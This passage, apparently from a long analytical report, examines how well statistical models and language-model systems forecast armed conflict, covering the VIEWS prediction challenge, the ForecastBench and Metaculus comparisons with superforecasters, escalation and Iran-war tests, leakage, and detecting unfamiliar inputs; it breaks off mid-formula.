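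The counts, which UCDP draws mostly from news reports, have gaps. Mittermaier and colleagues say that the events UCDP records are accurate enough for this kind of forecasting, but that it is hard to know how much violence goes unreported. Even datasets with similar sources differ in many of the events they list for the same conflicts. At a Berlin meeting described in the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025), participants complained that datasets often overlook small or informal armed groups, and worried about the decline of local journalism. These gaps probably harm forecasts of new wars most, because the earliest signs of a new war may be small incidents in places with few reporters.

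### The "hard problem"

Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, focus on outbreaks in previously peaceful countries, which are difficult to predict because they are rare. For example, suppose a model detects 80 percent of violent months and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of peaceful ones. Among 1,000 country-months in places already at war, 800 of them violent, it gives 640 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so 98 percent of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 country-months in peaceful places, with 5 outbreaks, it gives 4 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only 7 percent of its warnings are right, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same in both groups.

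Mueller and Rauh try to extract more information from the peaceful cases by using news, because coverage can change before anyone has been killed. They summarise more than four million newspaper articles with a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They then feed the share of each topic into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. An earlier version of *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, which used 3.8 million articles, found that forecasting hard cases is possible despite the small number of examples.

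Predicting new wars can count as possible even if most warnings are wrong. Mueller and Rauh feed their risk estimates into a simple model of a decision-maker, which seems the right way to judge them. A warning that is right 7 percent of the time justifies any precaution that costs less than 7 percent of the harm it would prevent. Sending a mediator or tasking a satellite could easily meet that test.

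### The 2023/24 challenge

In an earlier VIEWS competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always forecast no change. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) say in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that researchers have become far better at predicting that conflicts will continue, but that useful prediction remains daunting.

One difficulty was that each forecast was a single number. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of 2 deaths both average 1.2, but a foreign ministry would treat them differently. VIEWS therefore asked for probability distributions in its 2023/24 challenge, which the German foreign ministry funded. Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions, most of them as sets of up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. The teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only earlier data. They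 then used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which had not yet happened. The second test is more trustworthy because nobody can adjust a model to fit events that haven't happened.

The main scoring rule was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the actual number of deaths. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared difference between F(x) and this term is the Brier score for the question "Will there be x deaths or fewer?" The CRPS is the sum of these scores over every possible x, and a lower CRPS is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is the number of deaths it was off by.

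In an example from Hegre and colleagues, one forecast gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, this forecast scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, it scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. A second forecast, with even odds of 0 and 120 deaths, scores 30 in both cases. If half of all months brought 101 deaths and the rest none, the second forecast would do better, averaging 30 against 41.41 for the first. But if 87 percent of months were peaceful, as in the real country data, the first forecast would average about 11.5 and do much better than the second.

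### Who beat the simple benchmarks?

The organisers compared the entries with very simple rules. Their scores for countries, averaged over all months, were:

| Benchmark | What it forecasts | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | No deaths anywhere | 87.34 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| Last month | Roughly the latest monthly count, repeated | 85.61 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
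| Conflictology | The country's last 12 monthly counts, each equally likely | 76.85 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |
| World history | Random monthly counts from any country over 20 years | 86.63 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |

Conflictology was the best of these on average, and it did even better in the true-future test. In February 2025, while that test was still running, PRIO reported that Conflictology led all entries at both the country and local levels. Two statistical models followed closely at the country level, one of them by Patrick Brandt. The other, from *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), sorts months into states of conflict and estimates the chances of moving between them.

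Conflictology cannot warn of new wars. If a country has had no conflict deaths for 12 months, all 12 values in its forecast are zero. In their preprint, Hegre and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that one of the entries, a statistical distribution fitted to each country's past deaths, is also "by construction" unable to predict outbreaks.

The forecast year also suited rules based on history. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports conflict deaths for almost the same period, August 2024 to July 2025. The highest totals were in Ukraine (57,166), Israel and Palestine (17,427), the Democratic Republic of Congo (14,537), Sudan (10,506), Russia (10,243) and Mexico (10,029). All six already had armed violence when the teams submitted their forecasts, so the challenge mostly tested how well models track existing conflicts.

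In February, the tree ensembles of Mittermaier and colleagues at the German armed forces' university in Munich ranked just behind Conflictology at the local level. The researchers later reported that VIEWS had ranked their models first among all contributions for local forecasts of the true future. But Conflictology was a benchmark rather than a contribution, so this ranking doesn't show whether the models overtook it. PRIO's February standings list the country-level order but not the margins.

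The ensembles work in two steps. A classifier estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell, and a second model estimates how many there would be if any occurred. If the classifier gives a 20 percent chance, 200 of the 1,000 values in the forecast come from the second model and the other 800 are zero. In the earlier test years, 2018 to 2023, the best of the three versions beat the best benchmark every year, by an average of 0.007 points of CRPS.

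The lead of 0.007 is real but small, partly because nearly all cells are peaceful and score close to zero whatever the method. When Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data and moved a tenth of the forecasts for violent cells to the wrong cells, the score worsened by 0.018 to 0.027. By that measure, the lead is equivalent to getting roughly another 3 or 4 percent of violent cells right, and probably more, since the death counts in real forecasts are also wrong.

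The lead also nearly disappeared in the years with the most deaths. The best version led by about 10 percent in 2018 and by 4 or 5 percent in 2019, 2020 and 2023, but by only 0.4 percent in 2021 and 2022. In 2022, the best ensemble had an error score of 1.1263, which was 1 percent lower than the 1.1375 that forecasting peace everywhere would have scored. Ukraine lies outside the local grid, so most of this error probably came from the war in Ethiopia.

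Like other systems, the ensembles were better at predicting where people would die than when. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 percent of the values were zero, and then a significant number of people died there. The model never rules out violence completely, though, and this lowered its overall ranking. When Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their main model against the five benchmarks country by country, it came only fifth on CRPS, because about half of all countries had no deaths in a given year, and no model can beat a constant forecast of zero in those countries. Among countries that did have deaths, it came first. The second ranking is much more relevant to a ministry that wants warnings.

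### Ukraine in February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a good test of how these methods handle sudden change. VIEWS had no local forecasts for Ukraine because its grid covered only Africa and the Middle East. Hegre and colleagues publish averages over all countries, not separate forecasts for Ukraine, but the benchmarks are simple enough to work out what they implied for Ukraine.

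Conflictology's forecast for 2022 used the months from November 2020 to October 2021, when the fighting in eastern Ukraine was at a low level. The highest number of deaths it could forecast in Ukraine for any month of 2022 was the number in the worst of those months, so it gave no chance to deaths on the scale of the invasion. Across all countries in 2022, it did worse than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. The best benchmark that year drew on world history. It used no information specific to Ukraine, but it gave every country a small chance of a month with very many deaths. Nine of the all-zero forecast's ten largest errors in the six test years were for Ethiopia and Ukraine, and six of those nine were in 2022.

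A method like Conflictology also adjusts slowly. If someone updated it every month, only one of its 12 values would reflect the invasion after the first month of war, and it would take seven months for most of them to do so. For the 2023 forecast, with data up to October 2022, nine of the 12 values came from months with full-scale fighting, and the method was useful again.

A model that gives more weight to the latest month adjusts faster, but it can also forecast too many deaths after fighting subsides. The last-month benchmark had an error score of 678.96 in 2023. The all-zero forecast's score equals the average number of deaths, which was only 53.54, so an error of 679 must come from forecasting far too many deaths. Hegre and colleagues say the benchmark failed to predict new wars from 2021 to 2023, but that can't be the main reason for its 2023 score. The most likely cause is the war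 in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Fighting there was intense in October 2022, the last month in the data, and a truce followed in November, but the benchmark repeated October's deaths for every month of 2023.

By late 2025, VIEWS was forecasting a large, continuing war in Ukraine. PRIO (2025) said that the model's projection for 2026 was below the 59,600 deaths recorded so far in 2025, partly because it accounts for the possibility that the war ends. PRIO also said that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative.

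### Forecasting a war under way

Once a war has started, forecasters have new data every day, but sudden changes still make forecasting difficult. In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, Teagan (2025) used five methods to forecast losses to the end of 2025, based on records from February 2022 to early July 2025. The records came from WarSpotting, a website that confirms each Russian loss from photographs or video.

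The paper's forecasts of Russian tank losses differ widely. ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series from its own recent values and errors, gave 63 to 65 losses a month in one passage and 80 to 100 in another. A neural network designed for sequences gave slightly more than 100 a month. XGBoost gave 3 to 5 a day in one passage and 4 to 8 in another, or up to about 240 a month. A planner estimating how long Russia's tanks would last could reach very different answers depending on the method. Teagan finished the paper in September 2025, too early to compare the forecasts with actual losses over the rest of the year.

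Most of the methods agreed that losses would stay fairly steady. This agreement may be due more to the methods than to the war, because they tend to smooth out sharp changes. Teagan notes that the sequence network may underrepresent sudden escalations, and that an LSTM, another type of neural network, often lagged behind abrupt shifts in the fighting.

The LSTM also learned that confirmed losses dip at weekends and jump on Mondays, when people upload their pictures. Teagan concludes that reporting habits seemed to shape its forecasts more than combat did. He left out June 2025 because the records were incomplete, and including that month could have made slow uploads look like a lull in fighting. A commander with classified damage reports would have better data, but those reports also arrive late and with gaps.

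### Is a risk ranking enough?

Modellers reply that a forecast can be useful without a date. In PRIO's announcement of its 2026 forecasts, Hegre, who leads VIEWS, called them "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties", since diplomacy or outside intervention can change a conflict's course. He argued that they can still help people on the ground decide where to direct attention and resources.

This argument works well for slow decisions. An army choosing which languages to teach, or an aid agency choosing where to store food, needs to know which places are most at risk over the next year or so, but not the month when fighting might start. Even then, the forecasts may not reach far enough ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a pattern-matching model against VIEWS, uses a six-month horizon because three months may be too short for a warning system and 12 months is probably beyond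 the limit of reliable prediction.

The argument is weaker for strategic warning, where the date matters a great deal. A ranking is also less informative if the countries at the top are already at war. Defence ministries lack a good ranking of the countries still at peace, and the challenge's main score is a poor measure of how well a model ranks them. For the main tree model, the correlation between each year's CRPS and that year's deaths was 0.99998, so the average score depends almost entirely on the number of deaths. Mueller and Rauh are right to focus on countries at peace. A team using a similar mix of conflict history and news topics entered the challenge, but PRIO did not name it among the leaders in February 2025. This is weak evidence against the approach, because a model could rank peaceful countries well and still score badly on the size of existing wars.

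PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and Canada use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning. In 2024, Canada's defence department and armed forces launched a challenge in which 10 teams forecast conflict deaths from VIEWS data and supply machine-generated explanations for their forecasts. But PRIO rarely learns how governments use its forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive, so it can't tell whether they have improved any decision. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization may provide an exception. It is working with VIEWS on a conflict index for a fund that would release money before a food crisis. The fund had not launched as of February 2026.

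## Do language models forecast unfamiliar conflicts any better?

Language models have an advantage over the statistical models because they can read text. If newspapers report that a country is moving field hospitals to the border of a peaceful neighbour, a language model can use that report even if no conflict database records field hospitals. Its training text also covers far more wars than any conflict dataset. Both advantages could well help language models forecast new wars, but the evidence is thin because most tests of these models cover other subjects and the few tests on conflict have serious flaws.

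### From a question to a probability

A language model by itself has no information about events after its training, so developers build search and other tools around it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a leading system from the company Cassi AI. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, and filters out anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

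*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates that good tools of this kind improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In one live test, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. Searching repeatedly, with early results guiding later searches, works better than searching once.

Most developers also average several forecasts, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If each run's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of m runs has an error variance of

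σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With a correlation of 0.6 between runs, averaging five runs removes about a third of the variance, and adding more runs can never remove more than 40 percent. Runs of one model share the same training and often the same news, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Some developers therefore add a model from another company. In an unfamiliar conflict, though, every company's model may have learned from the same misleading history, and averaging would then make a shared mistake look better supported than it is.

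Many developers then recalibrate the result. They fit two numbers, a and b, to the system's past forecasts and their outcomes, and replace each probability p with

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b))

Metaculus found that multiplying the log odds of a forecast by a number, a, and adding another number, b, improved the Brier scores of bots, its term for automated forecasters, by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 80 percent becomes 89 percent and a forecast of 10 percent becomes less than 4 percent. This helps a system whose past forecasts were too close to 50 percent. But a and b come from past questions, mostly on ordinary subjects, and a correction that works for elections and share prices could lower the forecast probability of a war so much that nobody acts on a useful warning.

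Some developers also prevent their systems from giving probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains in a forecasting tournament. This limit can inflate forecasts of rare events. A system that makes monthly forecasts for 150 peaceful countries and never goes below 2 percent would predict an average of at least three new wars every month.

### Leakage

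Suppose an army wants to know whether a language model would have foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It could give the model the news up to January 2022 and ask for a probability, but a current model's training text includes accounts of the invasion. Researchers call it leakage when information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to be forecasting it. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned doesn't work well. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52 percent gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

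A search meant to return only articles from before an event can also reveal the outcome to a model trained before it happened. The search engine may give an article the wrong date, or a page first published before the event may contain later updates.

A little leakage can change the outcome of a close comparison. Metaculus discusses a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd, where lower is better. If the system's score without leakage were 0.0953, finding the answers to only three or four questions could have lowered it to 0.0934. The system also beat the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, which they didn't do for the crowd's. An informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed.

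A stronger system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions from ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster (someone selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). Its developers found leakage in 1.65 percent of search results. One forecast can draw on many search results, so the share of forecasts affected could be larger.

The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as the VIEWS organisers did in their true-future test. This works well for questions about inflation or elections, which come up often, but it is very slow for new wars. A ministry testing a model released in June can count only the wars that have started since June. By the time enough wars have started for a useful test, developers will have replaced the model several times.

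### The best systems roughly match skilled people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. A program generates half of the questions from data series, including share prices and ACLED's records of political violence. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where a crowd has already assigned them probabilities.

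In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41 percent of the time. These results do not establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though the institute says the overlapping margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead.

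The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute warns that the statistical adjustment linking those predictions to today's questions becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters who answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. The bots' scores against the professionals have been:

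| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Did the professionals win significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means giving that outcome a probability about 22 percent higher, such as 73 percent where the other side gives 60. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 60.2 and 60 percent. The professionals' lead has therefore nearly vanished, although Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score.

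Only the best bots reached this parity. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A defence ministry that buys or builds an average system shouldn't expect it to match a professional.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots, also suggest that the best bots and the best people are close in skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen, which makes an AI forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. It gives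 whether the US will attack Iran as an example question, so these tournaments do cover war, but their rankings don't separate war questions from the others.

### Objections to the ForecastBench result

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that about eight people answered each question, compared with 16 or more in its basic paid service.

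These are fair criticisms, and a better-organised human team might well have scored higher. But Metaculus recruits new people each season and finds a similar near-tie. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks fresh, and cited the large lead that professionals had at the time. Metaculus only later published the spring and summer results, in which that lead had almost disappeared.

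Good Judgment's second complaint, which matters more for military forecasting, is that few of the questions are truly novel, even in the market half of ForecastBench. The institute treats that half as the better test of judgement about one-off events. Its examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach both with ordinary records of goals and temperatures. Other market questions are about casualties in wars already under way, and the statistical models also handle these fairly well.

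An independent reanalysis of the benchmark supports this complaint. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and found that half of the questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, meaning the crowd regarded them as nearly settled. A question about a surprise attack may also look nearly settled shortly before the attack, but most questions with such prices turn out as expected.

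The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact market price.

Dominus tests how far copying the market price could explain the scores. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who submits the latest price scores zero. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 resolved market questions that superforecasters answered, their average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, for a score of −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 on a different set of questions. Neither result could come from copying alone, although both the system and the superforecasters may have started from the price and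 adjusted it. Several superforecasters mention the price in their written explanations.

Most systems did far worse. Of the 527 forecasters with enough data, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without showing them the market price. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

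Almost all of these simple models' apparent skill came from the crowd's forecasts. Cassi's system has search and other tools, so it would probably lose much less without a market price, but nobody has published that comparison. The comparison matters for strategic warning because a new crisis may have no active market, and a warning is most valuable when the crowd hasn't yet given it.

Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times found something similar when it compared an AI forecaster, financial markets and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100 percent while the market stayed in the low 90s.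 Rate decisions are a narrow subject with an unusually well-informed market, so the result provides little direct evidence about forecasting war. But it shows how an AI system can be accurate on average without adding anything to what people already believe.

### Escalation in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether language models could predict escalation in 22 countries, defined as deaths in fighting over a 30-day period exceeding 130 percent of a recent baseline. It compared Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o with a logistic regression trained on the first 60 percent of each country's months. All three were tested on the same 660 later cases, 132 of which were escalations.

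Nemkova wanted to know whether the models do worse on wars that the English-language media neglect, and so measured each country's coverage as the number of English-language news articles about it per violent event or protest there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. The study classes seven countries as under-covered, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, and four as over-covered (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland).

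The study's main measure is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of escalations that get a warning:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A forecaster who always predicts escalation has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, here 132/660 or 0.2, so its F1 is 0.333. Higher is better. The results were:

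| Forecaster | Under-covered (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Middle (74 in 330) | Over-covered (5 in 120) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, country and date only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and date only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
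| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 over-covered cases and so missed all five escalations among them, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Overall, GPT-4o did no better than always predicting escalation. Nemkova concludes that the models classify countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting what will happen in a particular month.

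That description fits most of the results, but the test made such behaviour likely. In the main condition, the models received only the name of the country and the dates, with no news to distinguish a tense month from a calm one. A person given so little information might also give the same answer every month. In at least one exception, GPT-4o predicted escalation in Nigeria in only four of 30 months and was right three times.

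The regression had much better information. Its eleven features described the most recent 30 days of violence, including total deaths, the largest event, and whether deaths were rising. They also included the two-week baseline, which probably helped a great deal, because fewer deaths count as an escalation after two quiet weeks.

In a second test, Nemkova gave the language models the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, and their overall F1 fell. This is stronger evidence against the models than the first test, because they did worse even with some relevant data. But they still had no death counts and no data from the latest 30 days, so the regression kept a large advantage.

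Part of the fall comes from F1 itself, which rewards a forecaster for constantly predicting escalation. In under-covered countries, giving Llama the event counts raised its precision from 0.252 to 0.300 and its accuracy from about 25 to 61 percent. Its F1 still dropped because it no longer caught every escalation. The regression flagged 64 percent of escalations in those countries but also 53 percent of the other months, while Llama with event counts flagged 40 percent of escalations and 31 percent of the other months. Neither is much use as a warning, and F1 overstates the gap between them. GPT-4o with event counts was worse than both, as its warnings in those countries were right less often than random ones would have been.

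The over-covered results depend on five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. The regression predicted all five but raised about 17 false alarms. It did far better than GPT-4o, which predicted no escalations, but different outcomes in a few months could change the score a lot.

Nemkova says that the findings should not be generalised to systems with search or to newer models that reason at length. The test is therefore good evidence against asking an older language model about a country without giving it supporting information. It is weak evidence about a system like Cassi's, which would start by reading the news. The neglected wars are still a concern for such systems, because a search can only find what has been written about them.

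### Eleven moments in the Iran war

The war between Iran, Israel and the United States that began on 28 February 2026 allowed a more realistic test. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) put 42 questions with checkable answers to five newer models whose training had ended before the war. The questions were spread over 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each moment, the models received news from 12 outlets. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the oldest were left out when the text became too long. The models had to analyse the situation and give a probability.

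Li and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the absolute gap between the probability and the outcome. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer of 50 percent always scores 0.5. The average was 0.72. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.75, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63.

This ranking of models is unreliable because the score rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of an event is q and a model states p, its expected score is

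1 − q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p

If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, an honest forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.58, but a forecast of 100 percent has an expected score of 0.70. The Brier score would penalise that exaggeration. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the results, and GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because its forecasts were more cautious.

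Differences between subjects are more informative. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects, such as whether attacks on tankers would disturb oil prices, and 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, but only 0.67 on both the spread of the war and political signals. On 3 March, when the questions were about more countries joining, new ground operations and Iranian support for Hezbollah, the average fell to 0.55, hardly better than always answering 50 percent. This makes sense, because a blocked strait raises oil prices in an unfamiliar war for the same reasons as in a familiar one, while a government's decision to join depends on people whose intentions may not appear in the news.

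The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, averaging 0.18. Li and colleagues think the models underestimated how firmly states hold to such commitments, even when their own survival is at stake.

In their answers for 27 February, the day before the strikes, the five models put the probability that the United States would strike Iranian territory at 75 to 90 percent. That is a good warning of a new war, and no model relying only on data on past deaths could have given it. But the news had already reported the largest American build-up in the region since 2003, and one source in the articles put the chance of military action at 90 percent. The models may have added little to what a careful reader of the same news would have concluded.

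The models' answers also changed with the question. On the same day, GPT-5.4 and Qwen gave a 60 percent chance, and Gemini 65 percent, that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action, though all three had put the chance of strikes at 75 percent or more. These answers are hard to reconcile, even though the two questions aren't exact opposites. When Li and colleagues asked how the confrontation would end, all the models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. A commander could have received a warning or a reassurance from the same model, depending on how the question was worded.

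The models did better at noticing that an old pattern might no longer hold. Iran responded weakly to American strikes in June 2025, and a forecaster relying on that precedent would have expected another weak response. Claude and Gemini both argued that the earlier war had changed Iran's calculations. This counts against the claim, made by an academic in the SCSP and CETaS study, that current systems tend to treat a new war like the last one. However, Claude was quoting an analyst from the news, so part of the credit belongs to that analyst.

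Li and colleagues designed the study to prevent leakage, but some later news seems to have reached Claude. When asked on 28 February's question set whether Iran would retaliate, Claude mentioned the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the paper's timeline places on 3 March. It also said that Iranian missiles had already hit American bases, which answers the question. Perhaps a news site had updated an article without changing its date. The other models' answers to this question show no sign of the later news, so the leak may not have affected most results. Claude's 95 percent forecast of retaliation, however, can't be counted as a prediction.

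Even without leakage, the average of 0.72 would be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues asked each model each question only once and included no human forecasters or simple statistical rule for comparison. The 42 questions also concern one war over eight days, so their outcomes are closely connected, and a forecaster who expected escalation everywhere could get many of them right on that assumption alone. Most importantly, the only build-up in the study led to war. Without a case like May 1973, when the Egyptian exercise ended without an attack, the study can't show how often the same models would have predicted a war that didn't happen.

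### From general questions to rare wars

Matching superforecasters on general questions is still relevant to war. The best systems can find recent information, weigh conflicting reports and give reasonable probabilities on subjects they were not specially built for. Those skills should carry over to military crises to some extent. It would be strange if a system that matched superforecasters on elections and sanctions were useless there, and results from models as old as GPT-4o are weak evidence that it would be.

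But forecasters can differ greatly in their skill at foreseeing new wars and still have similar average scores over general questions. Suppose one of the superforecasters' 57 market questions had been about a war that most forecasters put at 2 percent, and the war happened. A forecaster who had given it 30 percent would score 0.49 on that question, while one who had given it 2 percent would score 0.96. Averaged over all 57 questions, the better forecast would improve the score by only 0.008. The 95 percent interval that Dominus calculates for the superforecasters' score extends about 0.017 in either direction, so a difference this small could not reliably distinguish the two forecasters.

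A system that forecasts as well as skilled people could still be of little use for surprise attacks if those people are poor at foreseeing them. It could also match them on average but fail in different cases, which would affect whether people should check its work.

In a direct test, language models, skilled people and a model such as VIEWS would all forecast whether violence will start in each country at peace, and would be scored once the outcomes were known. At the 0.5 percent monthly rate in the earlier example, 150 peaceful countries would produce about nine new conflicts a year, so it would probably take several years of forecasts to tell which of two good forecasters is better.

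## Can a model recognise that an input is unfamiliar?

A model that fails on novel cases would be much less dangerous if it flagged them, because an analyst could then set its forecast aside. Existing methods can flag some novel inputs, mainly those that lie far from past cases on a variable the model uses. They miss many others, and may be unable to detect that a familiar sign has changed its meaning.

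### High confidence far from the data

A model can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, so the simplest approach, distrusting any forecast made with low confidence, won't catch every unfamiliar input. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, has to divide a total probability of 1 among the categories in its training data, so a network trained only on cats and dogs can't answer "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a network may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

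A model's confidence can even rise as inputs get further from its training data. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. When an input moves in a fixed direction, far enough from the training data, such a network's score for each category changes at a constant rate. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in almost every direction, the gap between one category's score and the others then keeps growing, so that category's probability approaches 100 percent. Likewise, the logistic regression in the earlier troop example gives a forecast of 99.99999 percent at 400,000 troops, ten times the largest build-up in its data.

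Rejecting low-confidence forecasts doesn't filter out these inputs, because the network gives them the highest confidence. The theorem assumes inputs with no upper limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range, but troop numbers and death counts have no fixed maximum. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial fix. It adds an extra category to the network and proves that the network favours this category over all others once inputs are far enough from the data.

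Models still struggle to recognise novel inputs that are closer to their training data. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image models with confidence thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the same thresholds accepted more than 60 percent of the novel ones. A text model that was 96 percent accurate on its own task accepted over 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets.

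Confidence is probably even less informative in conflict forecasting. A model that gives a country a 0.5 percent chance of war is 99.5 percent confident of peace, and it will give a similar number for almost every peaceful country, familiar or not. A rule that flagged forecasts near 50 percent would mostly pick out countries with intermittent fighting, which are the most common cases in the training data.

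### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance in the world (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge (epistemic). If 500 of 1,000 similar military build-ups led to an attack, the forecast for the next one is 50 percent, and ten more cases would hardly change it. If only two build-ups are on record and one led to an attack, the forecast is also 50 percent, but ten more cases could change it greatly.

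Comparing several models is one way to separate the two. If their forecasts p have the average p̄, the total variance of the outcome is

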